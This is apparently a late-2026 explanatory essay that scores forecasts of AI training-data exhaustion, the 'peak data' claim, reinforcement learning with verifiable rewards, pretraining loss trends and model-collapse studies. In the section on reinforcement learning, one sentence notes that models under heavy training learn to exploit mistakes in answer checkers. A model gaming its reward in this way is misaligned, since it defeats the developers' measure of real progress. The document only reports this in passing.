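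The experiments by Mohri and colleagues suggest the same about quality, since their larger models did best on unfiltered text when given enough computation. Both factors that turn 510 trillion raw tokens into 300 trillion effective ones therefore depend on how much computation a developer can afford. As computation gets cheaper, the effective stock grows even if people write no new text.

Developers already repeat text. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) gives an unusually full account. The model processed 23.8 trillion tokens, of which 13.7 trillion were distinct, an average of 1.73 epochs. Its developers trained it on the code 2.32 times and the scientific and technical text 2.11 times, but used about 70% as many tokens of non-English web text as they had collected. They evidently preferred repeating their best text to using everything they had. By the formula above, the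 repeated code kept about 98% of the value of fresh code.

### Computation and overtraining

The 2028 date assumes compute-optimal training, so the stock of text also determines how much computation a developer can use before text runs short. Training takes C = 6ND operations, and the 20-token rule sets D = 20N. Substituting N = D/20 gives

C = 6 × (D/20) × D = 0.3 × D²

For 300 trillion tokens, C is 0.3 × (3 × 10^14)², or about 3 × 10^28 operations, and the model has 15 trillion parameters. Villalobos and colleagues give 5 × 10^28 operations because they use a stock of about 400 trillion tokens, for which C is 0.3 × (4 × 10^14)², or 4.8 × 10^28. Part of the extra 100 trillion tokens is probably new writing, since they assume the web grows by up to 10% a year.

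Developers are still far from either figure. Mohri and colleagues cite an estimate of 5 × 10^26 operations for frontier pretraining, about one-sixtieth of 3 × 10^28. Under the 20-token rule, a model trained with that much compute would need only 41 trillion tokens.

Overtraining would use up the text sooner. A model overtrained by a factor of 5 is trained on 100 tokens per parameter instead of 20, which takes about 2.2 times as much text (the square root of 5) as training a compute-optimal model with the same computation. Villalobos and colleagues projected that the stock would run out by 2027 if developers overtrained by a factor of 5, and by 2025 if they overtrained by a factor of 100.

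These factors came from a simple model of profit, in which better quality increases use, higher prices reduce it, and a developer picks the model size, amount of text and price that together earn the most. The most profitable choice is close to the 20-token rule when customers care little about price, but shifts to a small, cheap and heavily overtrained model when they care a great deal. The researchers considered a factor of 5 reasonable for the largest models and noted that developers overtrain small models much more, with factors of about 100 for Meta's Llama 3 8B and about 10 for Llama 3 70B.

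The 2025 date has failed. No developer reported a training set anywhere near 300 trillion tokens by the end of that year. Some did overtrain by a factor of 100, but only with small computing budgets. Meta trained Llama 4 Scout, which uses 17 billion parameters for each token, on about 40 trillion tokens. That is over 2,300 tokens per active parameter, more than 100 times the 20-token rule, but the training took only about a tenth of the computation Meta had used for its largest Llama 3.1 model. Epoch AI had stated its condition in advance, so the strict mark for "100x overtraining exhausts the stock by 2025" is "untestable", but the suggestion that overtraining this much might be worthwhile for frontier models has failed.

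A closed laboratory could in principle have used up the stock without telling anyone. To process 300 trillion tokens with 5 × 10^26 operations, it would have to train a model with about 280 billion active parameters on more than 1,000 tokens per parameter, overtraining it by a factor of more than 50. That is well outside the range that Epoch AI considered reasonable for the largest models.

### Published training sets, 2024 to 2026

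The table below gives training-set sizes reported by developers. The 2026 figures come from *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) and *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), JD.com's *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026), *Motif 3* (2026) and the Beam report. The forecast covers only human-written text, so the last column matters as much as the total.

| Model | Date | Tokens, in trillions | What the count includes |
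|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 15.6 | Text and code |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 14.8 | Text and code |
| Llama 4 Scout | April 2025 | About 40 | Text, images and video |
| Qwen3 | May 2025 | About 36 | Text and code, with trillions of synthetic tokens |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 15.5 | Text and code |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | About 30.5 | The 15.5 for Kimi K2, then about 15 of mixed text and images |
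| GLM-5 | February 2026 | 28.5 | Pretraining total, up from 23 for GLM-4.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2026 | 33 | Text and code; shares of repeated and synthetic text not stated |
| Nemotron 3 Super | April 2026 | 25 | Text and code, some of it synthetic |
| JoyAI-LLM Flash | April 2026 | 20.7 | Text and code, some of it synthetic |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | June 2026 | 20 | Text and code, some of it synthetic |
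| Motif 3 | August 2026 | 12.5 | Tokens longer than usual; over 15 by other developers' tokenisers |
| Beam | November 2026 | 23.8 | 13.7 distinct, the rest repeats |

The amount of text in a token depends on the tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens. Motif 3's tokeniser can join several words into one token, so its 12.5 trillion tokens hold as much text as more than 15 trillion from any other tokeniser in the developers' comparison. A 20% difference between rows may therefore not reflect a difference in the amount of text.

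The largest set is about 13% of the central estimate of 300 trillion tokens and 40% of its lower bound, and part of it is images and video. Of the 2026 reports above, only the Beam report separates distinct tokens from repeats across the whole mix. Its 13.7 trillion distinct tokens are about a seventh of the roughly 100 trillion that Epoch AI's arithmetic implies.

### Have training sets stopped growing?

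Three doublings would take the largest training set from 40 trillion tokens in April 2025 to 320 trillion. At the 2022 forecast's pace of one doubling every 15.8 months, that would take just under four years, and the set would pass 300 trillion in early 2029. At the 2024 forecast's faster pace of 2.4-fold growth a year, it would pass 300 trillion in the middle of 2027.

Neither trend has held so far. If the slower trend had continued from April 2025, training sets would reach about 96 trillion tokens by December 2026. Epoch AI's figures, about 10 trillion tokens in mid-2024 and growth of 2.4 times a year, give about 90 trillion by the same date. The largest 2026 training set in the table has 33 trillion. If growth resumed now from 40 trillion at the slower pace, the date when training sets use all public text would slip to late 2030, which is still inside the forecast's 80% interval.

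Individual developers have changed the amount of training text they use in different ways. DeepSeek more than doubled it between V3 and V4, and GLM-5 used about a quarter more than GLM-4.5. NVIDIA trained Nemotron 3 Super, which has 12 billion active parameters, on 25 trillion tokens, but trained the larger Nemotron 3 Ultra, which has 55 billion, on 20 trillion. Ultra still took between three and four times as much computation. NVIDIA therefore probably did not expect more text to be the best use of its money, although the larger model also brought it closer to the rule of 20 tokens per parameter.

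The plateau does not prove that developers have run out of text, because a good deal is available even to teams that collect none themselves. *Curating 25 Trillion Tokens for LLM Pretraining* (Held, 2026) describes how the Marin project gathered 152 open datasets containing 25.25 trillion tokens. Removing duplicates across the whole collection took out only 2.13 trillion. Most of the remaining 23 trillion came from a handful of laboratories that release their data, so it is not an independent measure of the web, and it may include synthetic text. But several of the training sets in the table are smaller than this free collection.

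The plateau in training set size among companies that publish is more likely due to a shortage of good text than a shortage of text overall. The Beam developers repeated their code and technical writing while leaving some of their multilingual web text unused. JD.com's team turned to tens of millions of PDF documents because, according to *JoyAI-LLM Flash*, high-quality specialised writing is scarce on the open web. The closed laboratories may well behave differently, so the plateau is weak evidence about the size of the world's largest training set.

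### Blocked crawlers and purchased text

Epoch AI treated the indexed web as available to anyone who could crawl it, but website owners have been restricting access. In *Consent in Crisis*, Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2024) audited 14,000 web domains that supply AI training sets. They read each site's terms of service and its robots.txt, a file that tells crawlers which pages to leave alone. In one year, from 2023 to 2024, sites fully closed off about 5% of the tokens in C4, a widely used web collection. Among the most important and actively maintained sites, the share was 28%. Terms of service restricted crawling for 45% of C4. The researchers warned that if developers respected these limits, training data would become less varied, less current and harder to scale up.

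The restrictions change the exhaustion date only slightly. With demand growing 2.4 times a year, losing 5% of the stock brings the date forward by less than a month, and losing 45% by about eight months. The restrictions also do not affect archives that developers have already collected. Developers mainly lose new writing from the best sources, which affects a model's knowledge of recent events more than the total number of tokens.

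Developers have also begun to pay for text. In February 2024 Reuters reported that Google would pay Reddit about $60 million a year for access to its posts. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that everything people have written on Reddit comes to about 600 billion tokens, or 0.2% of the effective stock. Anthropic bought millions of printed books, cut off the bindings and scanned the pages, according to a June 2025 US court ruling. At 100,000 words each, even five million books would yield about 0.6 trillion tokens. Such purchases make sense as a way to get better text or a clearer legal right to use it, but they add almost nothing to the quantity.

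Commissioning new text would not help much either. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that ten million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours every day would produce 70 trillion words in a year and cost hundreds of billions of dollars in wages. Private writing is the only human source large enough to change the forecast. They estimate that social media platforms and messaging apps each hold about a quadrillion tokens, and that using all this private text would delay the bottleneck by about a year and a half. They doubt this will happen because it would gravely violate users' privacy and because competing companies control the text.

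### Scoring the forecast in December 2026

The forecast period of 2026 to 2032 has not ended, and there is no public sign that any training set is yet as large as the stock of public text. The median date of 2028 and the 2027 date for fivefold overtraining have not passed either, but the 2027 date now looks unlikely. To meet it, a developer would have to train on about nine times as many tokens as any published training set from 2026 contains.

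The forecast's growth rate can already be partly checked. Among developers who publish their figures, training sets have grown more slowly than the projected 2.4 times a year since mid-2024. Epoch AI gave a 95% interval for that rate, and its lower end, about 1.9 times a year, would imply a training set of 47 trillion tokens by now. The largest published set is slightly smaller than that. Judging by published figures, the projection of demand was too high, though one large training run with undisclosed data figures could reverse that conclusion.

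The size of the stock is harder to judge because nobody can count it directly. Anyone testing the estimate must decide how strictly to remove duplicates, how much text to filter out and how many epochs to allow. Reasonable changes to these choices can move the answer from one end of the estimate's interval to the other, a tenfold difference.

Epoch AI's researchers wrote that public human text could not sustain scaling beyond this decade, but they expected developers to get around the limit with synthetic data, other kinds of data and more efficient training. They also worked out what would happen if developers had no new text and kept enlarging their models. Under the corrected scaling law, a compute-optimal model trained on 300 trillion tokens has about 0.023 of loss left to remove, and a model of unlimited size trained on the same text still has about 0.011. The gains from enlarging the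 model would last three to six years and match those from scaling up compute-optimal training by as much as a hundredfold. A developer who exhausted the stock of text in 2028 would therefore not reach the plateau until the early 2030s.

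## The claim of "peak data" and the end of pretraining, December 2024

Ilya Sutskever made the most widely quoted statement about the shortage of text, though it contained no estimate. He had left OpenAI in 2024 and started a company called Safe Superintelligence. On 13 December that year, he accepted an award at NeurIPS, a leading AI research conference, and told the audience that "pre-training as we know it will unquestionably end," according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI's Ilya Sutskever predicts major shift in AI development* (2024).

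Ilya Sutskever argued that computation keeps growing through better hardware, better algorithms and larger clusters, but the data is not growing "because we have but one internet". In the passage transcribed in CEOInterviews' *Ilya Sutskever on AI pre-training*, he compared data to a fossil fuel and said that "we've hit peak data and there'll be no more".

Sutskever gave no date, and he was less gloomy than the phrase "peak data" suggests. According to a news report reprinted by Low (2024), he believed existing data could still take AI further. He also expected the field to find something else to scale, and suggested agents, synthetic data and more computation when a model answers. McKay, in *Ilya Sutskever Signals the End of Current AI Training Methods*, recounts Sutskever's example from biology, in which human ancestors departed from the brain-to-body-mass ratio found in other mammals.

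Elon Musk, whose company xAI makes the Grok models, went further in January 2025. He said in a streamed conversation that in 2024 developers had exhausted "basically the cumulative sum of human knowledge" for training.

Both men spoke soon after bad news about large training runs. In November 2024 Reuters reported Sutskever's view that the results of scaling up pretraining had plateaued. Bloomberg reported that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, had fallen short of the company's hopes and that Google and Anthropic had similar trouble, partly because new high-quality human text was hard to find. Some sceptics concluded that deep learning was "hitting a wall". *No, deep learning is (probably) not hitting a wall*, published by the Brussels think tank CFG, called that conclusion premature because pretraining is only one part of building a model.

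People who repeat the phrase "peak data" may mean that the supply of text has stopped growing, that larger pretraining runs are no longer worthwhile, or that progress now has to come from somewhere else. Someone could accept any one of these claims and reject the other two.

### Had the supply of text stopped growing?

The claim is literally false, because people are still writing. But text grows by perhaps 10% a year at most, while computing power grows much faster. The supply of text is therefore nearly fixed relative to computing power, which is enough for Sutskever's argument.

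The published figures contradict Musk's version. The largest training sets that developers had disclosed by then held 15 to 18 trillion tokens, about 6% of Epoch AI's estimate of the effective stock. Three months later, Meta disclosed a training set more than twice as large. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes xAI's own Grok 4, released in July 2025, as pretrained on more data than any earlier model.

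Developers can also make a fixed supply of text more useful. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (2026), Patel and Han trained small models on every combination of public datasets and model designs from 2019 to 2025 and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data cut the computation needed for a given score by a factor of 12.0, and better model designs cut it by a factor of 3.7. The gain from data came partly from collecting more pages and partly from better extraction and filtering. The runs used at most 10^19 operations, millions of times fewer than a frontier model uses, and Patel and Han expect careful selection to matter less for large models. They also point out that there is a limit to how much a developer can improve a fixed collection.

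How far the existing text would stretch is a matter of arithmetic. Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI hardware on the forum LessWrong, made an estimate later in December 2024. He guessed that at least 50 trillion tokens of web text were of some use and that developers could train on them five times with little penalty, which gives 250 trillion. He also assumed that large models need about 60 tokens per parameter instead of 20, so that N = D/60 and

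C = 6 × (D/60) × D = 0.1 × D²

For 250 trillion tokens, C is 0.1 × (2.5 × 10^14)², or about 6 × 10^27 operations. Nesov concluded that the shortage of natural text would not be a serious problem before that point. With fifteen passes over the text and some loss of quality, it might last until about 5 × 10^28 operations.

His estimate depends on the model's design. Sparse models, which use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, probably need more text per active parameter. *How to update if pre-training is dead* suggests 240 tokens per active parameter for a model that uses one in 32 of its parameters. At that ratio, the same 250 trillion tokens would be enough for a training run of only about 1.6 × 10^27 operations. In a December 2026 reply to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, Nesov guessed that Anthropic's next large pretraining run would take about 1.5 × 10^27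 operations. So a shortage of text could start to limit the training of very sparse models in 2027. These are all outsiders' guesses, and nobody has published the ratio of tokens to active parameters for a frontier model.

### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

OpenAI released Orion in February 2025 under the name GPT-4.5. Transformer says people widely saw it as disappointing, and quotes Josh You, an Epoch AI analyst, who believes OpenAI found it worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet. It was also expensive, at 15 times GPT-4o's price for input text and 10 times for output text, according to Lockwood's *GPT 4.5*.

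GPT-4.5 may still have been about as good as its training computation implied. *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, by tmychow, uses Meta's eight text-only Llama 3 models, from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, to estimate how benchmark scores rise with pretraining computation. GPT-4.5 used about ten times as much computation as GPT-4, and its scores were on or above the trend. The test is rough because it applies one company's curve to another company's models. GPT-4.5 also benefited from two more years of research than GPT-4, so merely matching the trend is a weaker result than it sounds.

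GPT-5, released in August 2025, very likely took less computation to train than GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). If OpenAI had kept using about a hundred times as much computation for each new generation, GPT-5 would have taken around 10^27 operations to train.

A shortage of text does not explain this choice well. The experiments on repeated text showed that a developer with plenty of computation and too little text should build a larger model and train it for more epochs, but OpenAI built a smaller one. According to Epoch AI, the company had found a better use for its computation in post-training, which takes less computation on a small model.

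Hardware was another constraint. You estimates that OpenAI had around 500,000 AI chips at the start of 2025 and that a run of 10^27 operations would have occupied at least 200,000 of them, probably more, for about three months. The company also needed chips to serve its users and run experiments. Few sites could host such a run, and OpenAI had already needed to split the training of GPT-4.5 across several clusters.

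There may also have been engineering failures. *gw's Shortform* (2026), by gw, argues that OpenAI tried and failed to scale up pretraining for two years and that the problem was resolved only in early 2026.

Data shortage could still have played a part, because a larger run needs more text and the extra text may be worse. Bloomberg's sources complained of this. But it was probably not the main reason for the smaller GPT-5, since cost, chips and better returns elsewhere are enough to explain that decision.

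### Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards

The better returns came largely from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a model practises on problems whose answers a program can check. A typical round goes like this:

1. The developer gives a pretrained model a problem, such as a mathematics question with a known answer or a programming task with tests.
2. The model writes several attempts, each with its own chain of reasoning. They differ because the model picks each token partly at random.
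3. A program checks every attempt and gives it a reward, for example 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.
4. The training algorithm adjusts the parameters so that the successful attempts become more likely and the failed ones less likely.
5. The developer repeats this over many problems.

In a common version of step 4, each attempt gets a score relative to the others on the same problem:

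score = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

Suppose a model makes eight attempts and two are right. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct attempt scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

This method does not need human-written solutions, because the new information comes from the checker, which can separate good reasoning from bad. A developer can reuse a problem as long as the model sometimes gets it wrong, and can generate new problems with a program. The method therefore avoids the limit that Sutskever described, except that the model still has to learn from human text first. Otherwise, it would almost never produce a correct attempt to reinforce.

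The Chinese company DeepSeek gave the best-known public demonstration in January 2025. Its researchers trained the base model of DeepSeek-V3 with reinforcement learning, without first showing it any worked solutions. They rewarded correct answers and a required layout. The model's accuracy on AIME 2024, a competition for strong high-school mathematicians, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%, and its chains of reasoning grew much longer. The output of this model, R1-Zero, often mixed languages and was hard to read, so the team added some worked examples and further rounds of training for the released version, DeepSeek-R1. By DeepSeek's own later figures, all this took about a twentieth of the chip-hours used for pretraining.

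Reinforcement learning's low use of computation was partly temporary. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* suggests that by the time of Grok 4 it used almost as much computation as pretraining. If so, developers could no longer expand it much faster than their total budgets. Sutskever has also objected that it yields relatively little learning for the computation it uses. A checker gives one result for an attempt that may run to thousands of tokens, whereas in pretraining the model gets feedback on every token. Checkers also contain mistakes, and a model under heavy training will learn to exploit them.

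Overall progress nevertheless sped up. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its index of AI capabilities rose almost twice as fast after April 2024 as in the two years before. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* finds strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributes it to reasoning models. The timing does not fit perfectly, since OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024, five months after April.

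In a late-2026 comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist writes that the pace of improvement in OpenAI's models roughly doubled once, in 2024, and that Anthropic's did the same only in late 2025. This would be expected if both companies had adopted large-scale reinforcement learning at different times. Many people instead credit Anthropic's acceleration to AI coding agents that help with the research.

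Sutskever was therefore right, at least for 2025, that progress would come from elsewhere. He restated his view in a November 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, co-author of the data experiment above, describing 2020 to 2025 as an age of scaling and the years after as a return to an age of research. He said another hundredfold increase in scale would make a difference but would not transform what AI can do.

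### Pretraining in 2026

Until November 2026, outsiders had little direct evidence about whether pretraining was still improving. OpenAI's chief scientist then published the company's measurements in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), which proposed that developers use pretraining loss as a shared measure of progress. Anthropic released its figures twelve days later.

The measure is the loss that the scaling laws predict. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The tester gives the model the first three words and looks up the probability it assigned to "chocolate". The loss, also called log-perplexity, is the negative logarithm of this probability, averaged over every token in a test text.

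On a test set drawn from OpenAI's own code, GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91 and a more recent model about 0.76, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). The typical probability assigned to the correct next token rose from about 40% for GPT-4 to 47% for the more recent model. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the data and found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that.

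Anthropic's figures appear in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) by Kaplan, who led the 2020 scaling law paper and is now the company's chief science officer. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 (Synced) lists them in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The loss fell from 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 to 0.279 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024. It was unchanged for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, but by November 2026 it had fallen to 0.237 for Claude Fable 5.2 and 0.225 for an unreleased model.

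Sutskever gave his talk in the middle of that flat stretch. OpenAI's curve was nearly flat then too, and thezvi (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reads it as showing little change in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. Sutskever therefore described late 2024 accurately, but anyone who treated the pause as permanent was mistaken.

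The two companies' figures also show how much progress came from outside pretraining. The index in the table below is Anthropic's internal version of Epoch AI's capabilities index. The companies measured loss on different test sets, so the figures can be compared only within each company.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
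| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |

OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3 scored 15 and 22 points higher than GPT-4o with almost no change in pretraining loss. GPT-4.5 scored 10 points higher than GPT-4o with a clearly lower loss. So in 2025 OpenAI could gain more from further training on a model of GPT-4o's quality than from a much larger pretraining run, though the larger run also helped. By late 2026 the leading models had both a much lower loss and far more reinforcement learning, and the table does not show how much each contributed.

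OpenAI's curve calls for some caution. The test set is small, and thezvi mentions a worry that the company may not have corrected for a change of tokeniser. The test set also consists of code, so training on more code would lower a model's loss on it without necessarily making the model better at predicting ordinary prose. Anthropic's separate figures make it unlikely that the whole improvement is an artefact, though its curve bends less sharply.

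The improvement also did not require enormous training runs, at least at Anthropic. 机器之心 reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the company, said most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 operations to train, and many took considerably less. Under the 20-token rule, a run of that size needs about 18 trillion tokens, or about 40 trillion with fivefold overtraining. Either amount is a small part of the effective stock. Kaplan credits better algorithms for most of the growth in capability. Nesov thinks the largest models, Mythos and Fable, may have exceeded 10^26, which would be consistent with McCandlish's statement about "most" models.

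Sutskever argued that pretraining would eventually end because the supply of data is fixed. In 2026 pretraining improved quickly while the published training sets stayed about the same size. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has revealed how much of its improvement came from more text, better-chosen text or synthetic text. If most of it came from synthetic text, a defender could say that pretraining "as we know it" had ended. But the phrase is so vague that Sutskever deserves little credit if it turns out to be true.

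Developers plan to continue pretraining. Pachocki wrote that a similar burst of pretraining advances could conceivably come as soon as 2027. Anthropic has postponed pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks to work on security and alignment, not because it lacked text. Sutskever's prediction about a hundredfold increase in scale remains untested because nobody has reported a run that large.

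### Is data like a fossil fuel?

Sutskever's comparison has some merit, because people built up the web over decades without thinking of AI, much as geological processes built up oil, and developers used the easiest part first. But "peak data" is a misleading name, because training on a web page doesn't use it up the way burning oil does. Other developers can still train on the page, and the same developer can use it again with a better model. Once developers had used all the text, their supply would stop growing, but it wouldn't fall as an oilfield's production does.

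Forecasts of peak oil have a mixed record. In 1956 the geologist M. King Hubbert forecast that oil production in the United States would peak between 1965 and 1970, depending on whether the country had 150 or 200 billion barrels in total. Production peaked in 1970 and had fallen by nearly half by 2008. Then companies learned to extract oil from shale at a price buyers would pay, and in 2018 production passed the 1970 record. Hubbert also expected world production to peak around 2000. By then, the world was producing about twice as much as his forecast peak, and production has risen further since.

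His arithmetic was sound, but the total was not fixed. Reserves are the oil that companies can profitably extract with current techniques, and both prices and techniques change. Better filtering, repeated training on the same text and cheaper computation have similarly raised estimates of the stock of usable text. Price matters less for text than for oil, because paying more adds very little to the supply.

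The closest parallel to Sutskever's forecast may be the peak in conventional crude oil, the kind that flows from ordinary wells. In 2010 the International Energy Agency judged that production of conventional crude had peaked in 2006. Total oil supply kept growing because shale and other sources added more than conventional crude lost. Someone who got the conventional peak about right would still have lost money betting on an oil shortage.

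## The prediction that models trained on model output would collapse

Sutskever named synthetic data as one possible way around the shortage of text. The easiest kind to produce is text written by an existing model, but by the time he spoke, several research groups had warned that training on such text would ruin later models. They had shown that models get steadily worse when each is trained on the output of the one before, and they expected something similar to happen to real models as AI text spread across the web.

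### Three sources of error

The best-known warning came from Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, which appeared in the journal Nature after circulating as a preprint from 2023. They used "model collapse" for a process in which each generation of models pollutes the training data of the next. They traced it to three kinds of error:

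- Statistical error arises because every sample is finite. If a phrase occurs in one sentence in a million and a model writes 100,000 sentences, the phrase will probably be missing from the next training set. The researchers considered this the main source.
- Expressivity error arises when a model can't represent the data exactly, however much of it there is, as when someone fits a single bell curve to data with two humps.
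- Approximation error comes from the training procedure, which may miss the best fit even with unlimited data and a perfectly flexible model.

The errors add up over the generations. In early collapse, a model loses the tails of the distribution, meaning rare words, facts and styles. In late collapse, its output has little in common with the original data and is usually much less varied.

For their language experiment, Shumailov and colleagues used OPT-125m, a small Meta model with 125 million parameters. They fine-tuned it (continued its training) on wikitext2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They cut the articles into blocks of 64 tokens and had the model write 64 more tokens after each block, which produced an artificial corpus of the same size. They trained the next model on that corpus and used it to generate another, and they published samples up to generation nine.

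They measured perplexity, which is the exponential of the loss. A model with a perplexity of 34 is as uncertain about the next token as if it had to choose among 34 equally likely ones. OPT-125m had a perplexity of 115 on the Wikipedia text before fine-tuning and 34 after fine-tuning on the real articles.

In one version of the experiment, the researchers trained each model for five epochs and kept none of the original data. They give the decline in performance as "from 20 to 28 perplexity points", which could mean a rise from 20 to 28 or a rise of 20 to 28 points. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, describe the graph in the preprint as a rise followed by a fall to a plateau 12.5% to 50% above the first model. A rise from 20 to 28 is 40%, which is within that range, so the first reading is more likely, although it doesn't match the starting figure of 34. On either reading,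 the later models still did far better than the model that had not been fine-tuned on Wikipedia articles.

In the other version, each model trained for ten epochs and every generation included a random 10% of the original data. The researchers report only "minor degradation" and give no figure in the text.

The published samples look much worse than one would expect from these averages. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the first model wrote somewhat muddled sentences about architecture, while the ninth-generation model listed jackrabbits with tails of various colours. The researchers suspected that repetition was the cause, but penalising it doubled the perplexity.

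Part of the damage may have come from the researchers' use of beam search to generate the text. Beam search looks for a highly probable continuation instead of picking tokens at random, so it drops unusual wording before any retraining. The experiment also covered only fine-tuning, on a model that was tiny even by 2023 standards. The researchers wrote that they could easily repeat it by training larger models from scratch, but chose not to because of the carbon emissions.

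They nevertheless drew broad conclusions. They wrote that indiscriminate training on model output "causes irreversible defects in the resulting models", and said the process was inevitable even under almost ideal conditions. They expected early developers to have an advantage, because later ones might struggle to train models without web pages collected before AI text became common. They said developers would need to preserve the original data and keep finding new data that models had not generated in order to sustain learning.

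### Image models and mad cow disease

A group at Rice University reached similar conclusions with image generators. Alemohammad, Casco-Rodriguez and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD*, named the problem Model Autophagy Disorder, after mad cow disease, which spread when farmers fed cattle the remains of other cattle. They trained every generation from scratch, mainly on photographs of faces and on handwritten digits, and compared three loops:

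- In the fully synthetic loop, each model after the first trained only on images from earlier models. Faces developed cross-hatched marks that grew stronger with each generation, and by the tenth generation the digits were illegible.
- In the synthetic augmentation loop, the researchers kept the full set of real photographs and added synthetic ones to it. The faces still got worse, but more slowly.
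- In the fresh data loop, every generation included new real data. Quality settled at a level that depended on the amounts of real and synthetic data, and the quality of the first model made no difference in the long run.

They also imitated people's tendency to keep the best-looking images by using a setting, found in many image generators, that favours typical, good-looking output over variety. With this setting, quality held up or improved, but variety disappeared faster. The digits stayed legible, but eventually the model drew each one nearly the same way every time.

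In simulations of the fresh data loop with simple bell curves, a moderate amount of synthetic data improved the model, because it carried over information from real data used to train earlier models. Beyond a threshold, more synthetic data made the model worse.

Alemohammad and colleagues described a "doomsday scenario" in which the disorder "could poison the entire Internet's data quality and diversity". Rice University's press release, *Breaking MAD*, is subtitled "Generative AI could break the internet", although Richard Baraniuk, who led the group, adds the condition that the problem goes uncontrolled for many generations. ScienceAlert's headline, *Cannibal AIs Could Risk Digital Mad Cow Disease Without Fresh Data*, included the condition that fresh data be absent. Other outlets were less careful. Schaeffer and colleagues quote The Wall Street Journal comparing training on model output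 to "inbreeding", and Scientific American saying that even small amounts of AI text eventually become "poisonous" to a model, which is a much stronger claim than either experiment supported.

### Refitting a bell curve

Statistical error can ruin a model even without the other two kinds of error. Suppose the real data follow a bell curve with a variance of 1. A developer draws 100 samples and fits a bell curve to them by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the curve that makes those samples most probable. The developer then discards the samples, draws 100 new ones from the fitted curve, and fits again.

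The fitted curve is on average slightly too narrow, because the developer measures the spread around the samples' own average, which suits them a little better than the true average does. With n samples, the expected variance shrinks by a factor of (n − 1)/n each time:

expected variance after t generations = ((n − 1)/n)^t

For 100 samples the factor is 0.99, and after 100 generations the expected variance is 0.99^100, or about 37% of the original.

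A typical chain ends up with less variance than the average across chains, because each generation multiplies the variance by a random factor and a few chains that happen to stay wide pull up the average. After 100 generations, a typical chain has about 13% of its original variance left. The centre of the curve also drifts, usually by something like 0.8 of the original standard deviation.

Even when the slight narrowing is corrected so that the estimated variance is right on average, the variance of the chain still ends up close to zero, as Xu, He and Cheng (2025) prove in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse*. The random factors are enough to cause this, though a typical chain takes about twice as long as it does without the correction.

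More samples slow the process. According to *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally, 2024), the standard deviation falls to zero in roughly n generations, where n is the number of samples. With 1,000 samples instead of 100, the expected variance after 100 generations is 90% of the original, and with a million it is 99.99%.

Rare items can disappear much sooner. Suresh and colleagues also found that the time a model takes to forget a word is roughly proportional to how often the word occurred in the original corpus. Suppose a model learns the observed word frequencies exactly and samples from them to write a new corpus of the same size. A word that occurred once has a 37% chance of being absent from the new corpus, however large the corpus is. For a word that occurred ten times, the chance is about 1 in 22,000. Real language models don't copy frequencies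 this literally, but the example shows why early collapse could begin at once while late collapse might take an extremely long time. Schaeffer and colleagues calculate that, under these simple assumptions and with as much text as people have written, developers could train trillions of generations of models before total collapse was near.

### Replacement and accumulation

The developer in the bell-curve example discards all the data after each fit. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) asked what happens if developers instead keep the old data and add the new. They called the first approach replacement and the second accumulation. They tested both on generative models, then used linear regression, where they could calculate the error exactly, to explain the results.

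In the regression example, a developer has T data points, each with d input values and an outcome that depends on the inputs plus random noise. The developer fits a line (or its equivalent in d dimensions), uses it to generate new outcomes with fresh noise, and fits again. The expected squared error of the first fit, beyond the unavoidable noise, is

s = noise variance × d/(T − d − 1)

Earlier work by Dohmatob, Feng and Kempe had shown that the error grows in direct proportion to the number of generations under replacement. Gerstgrasser and colleagues derived the formula for accumulation:

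replacement: error after t generations = s × t

accumulation: error after t generations = s × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/t²)

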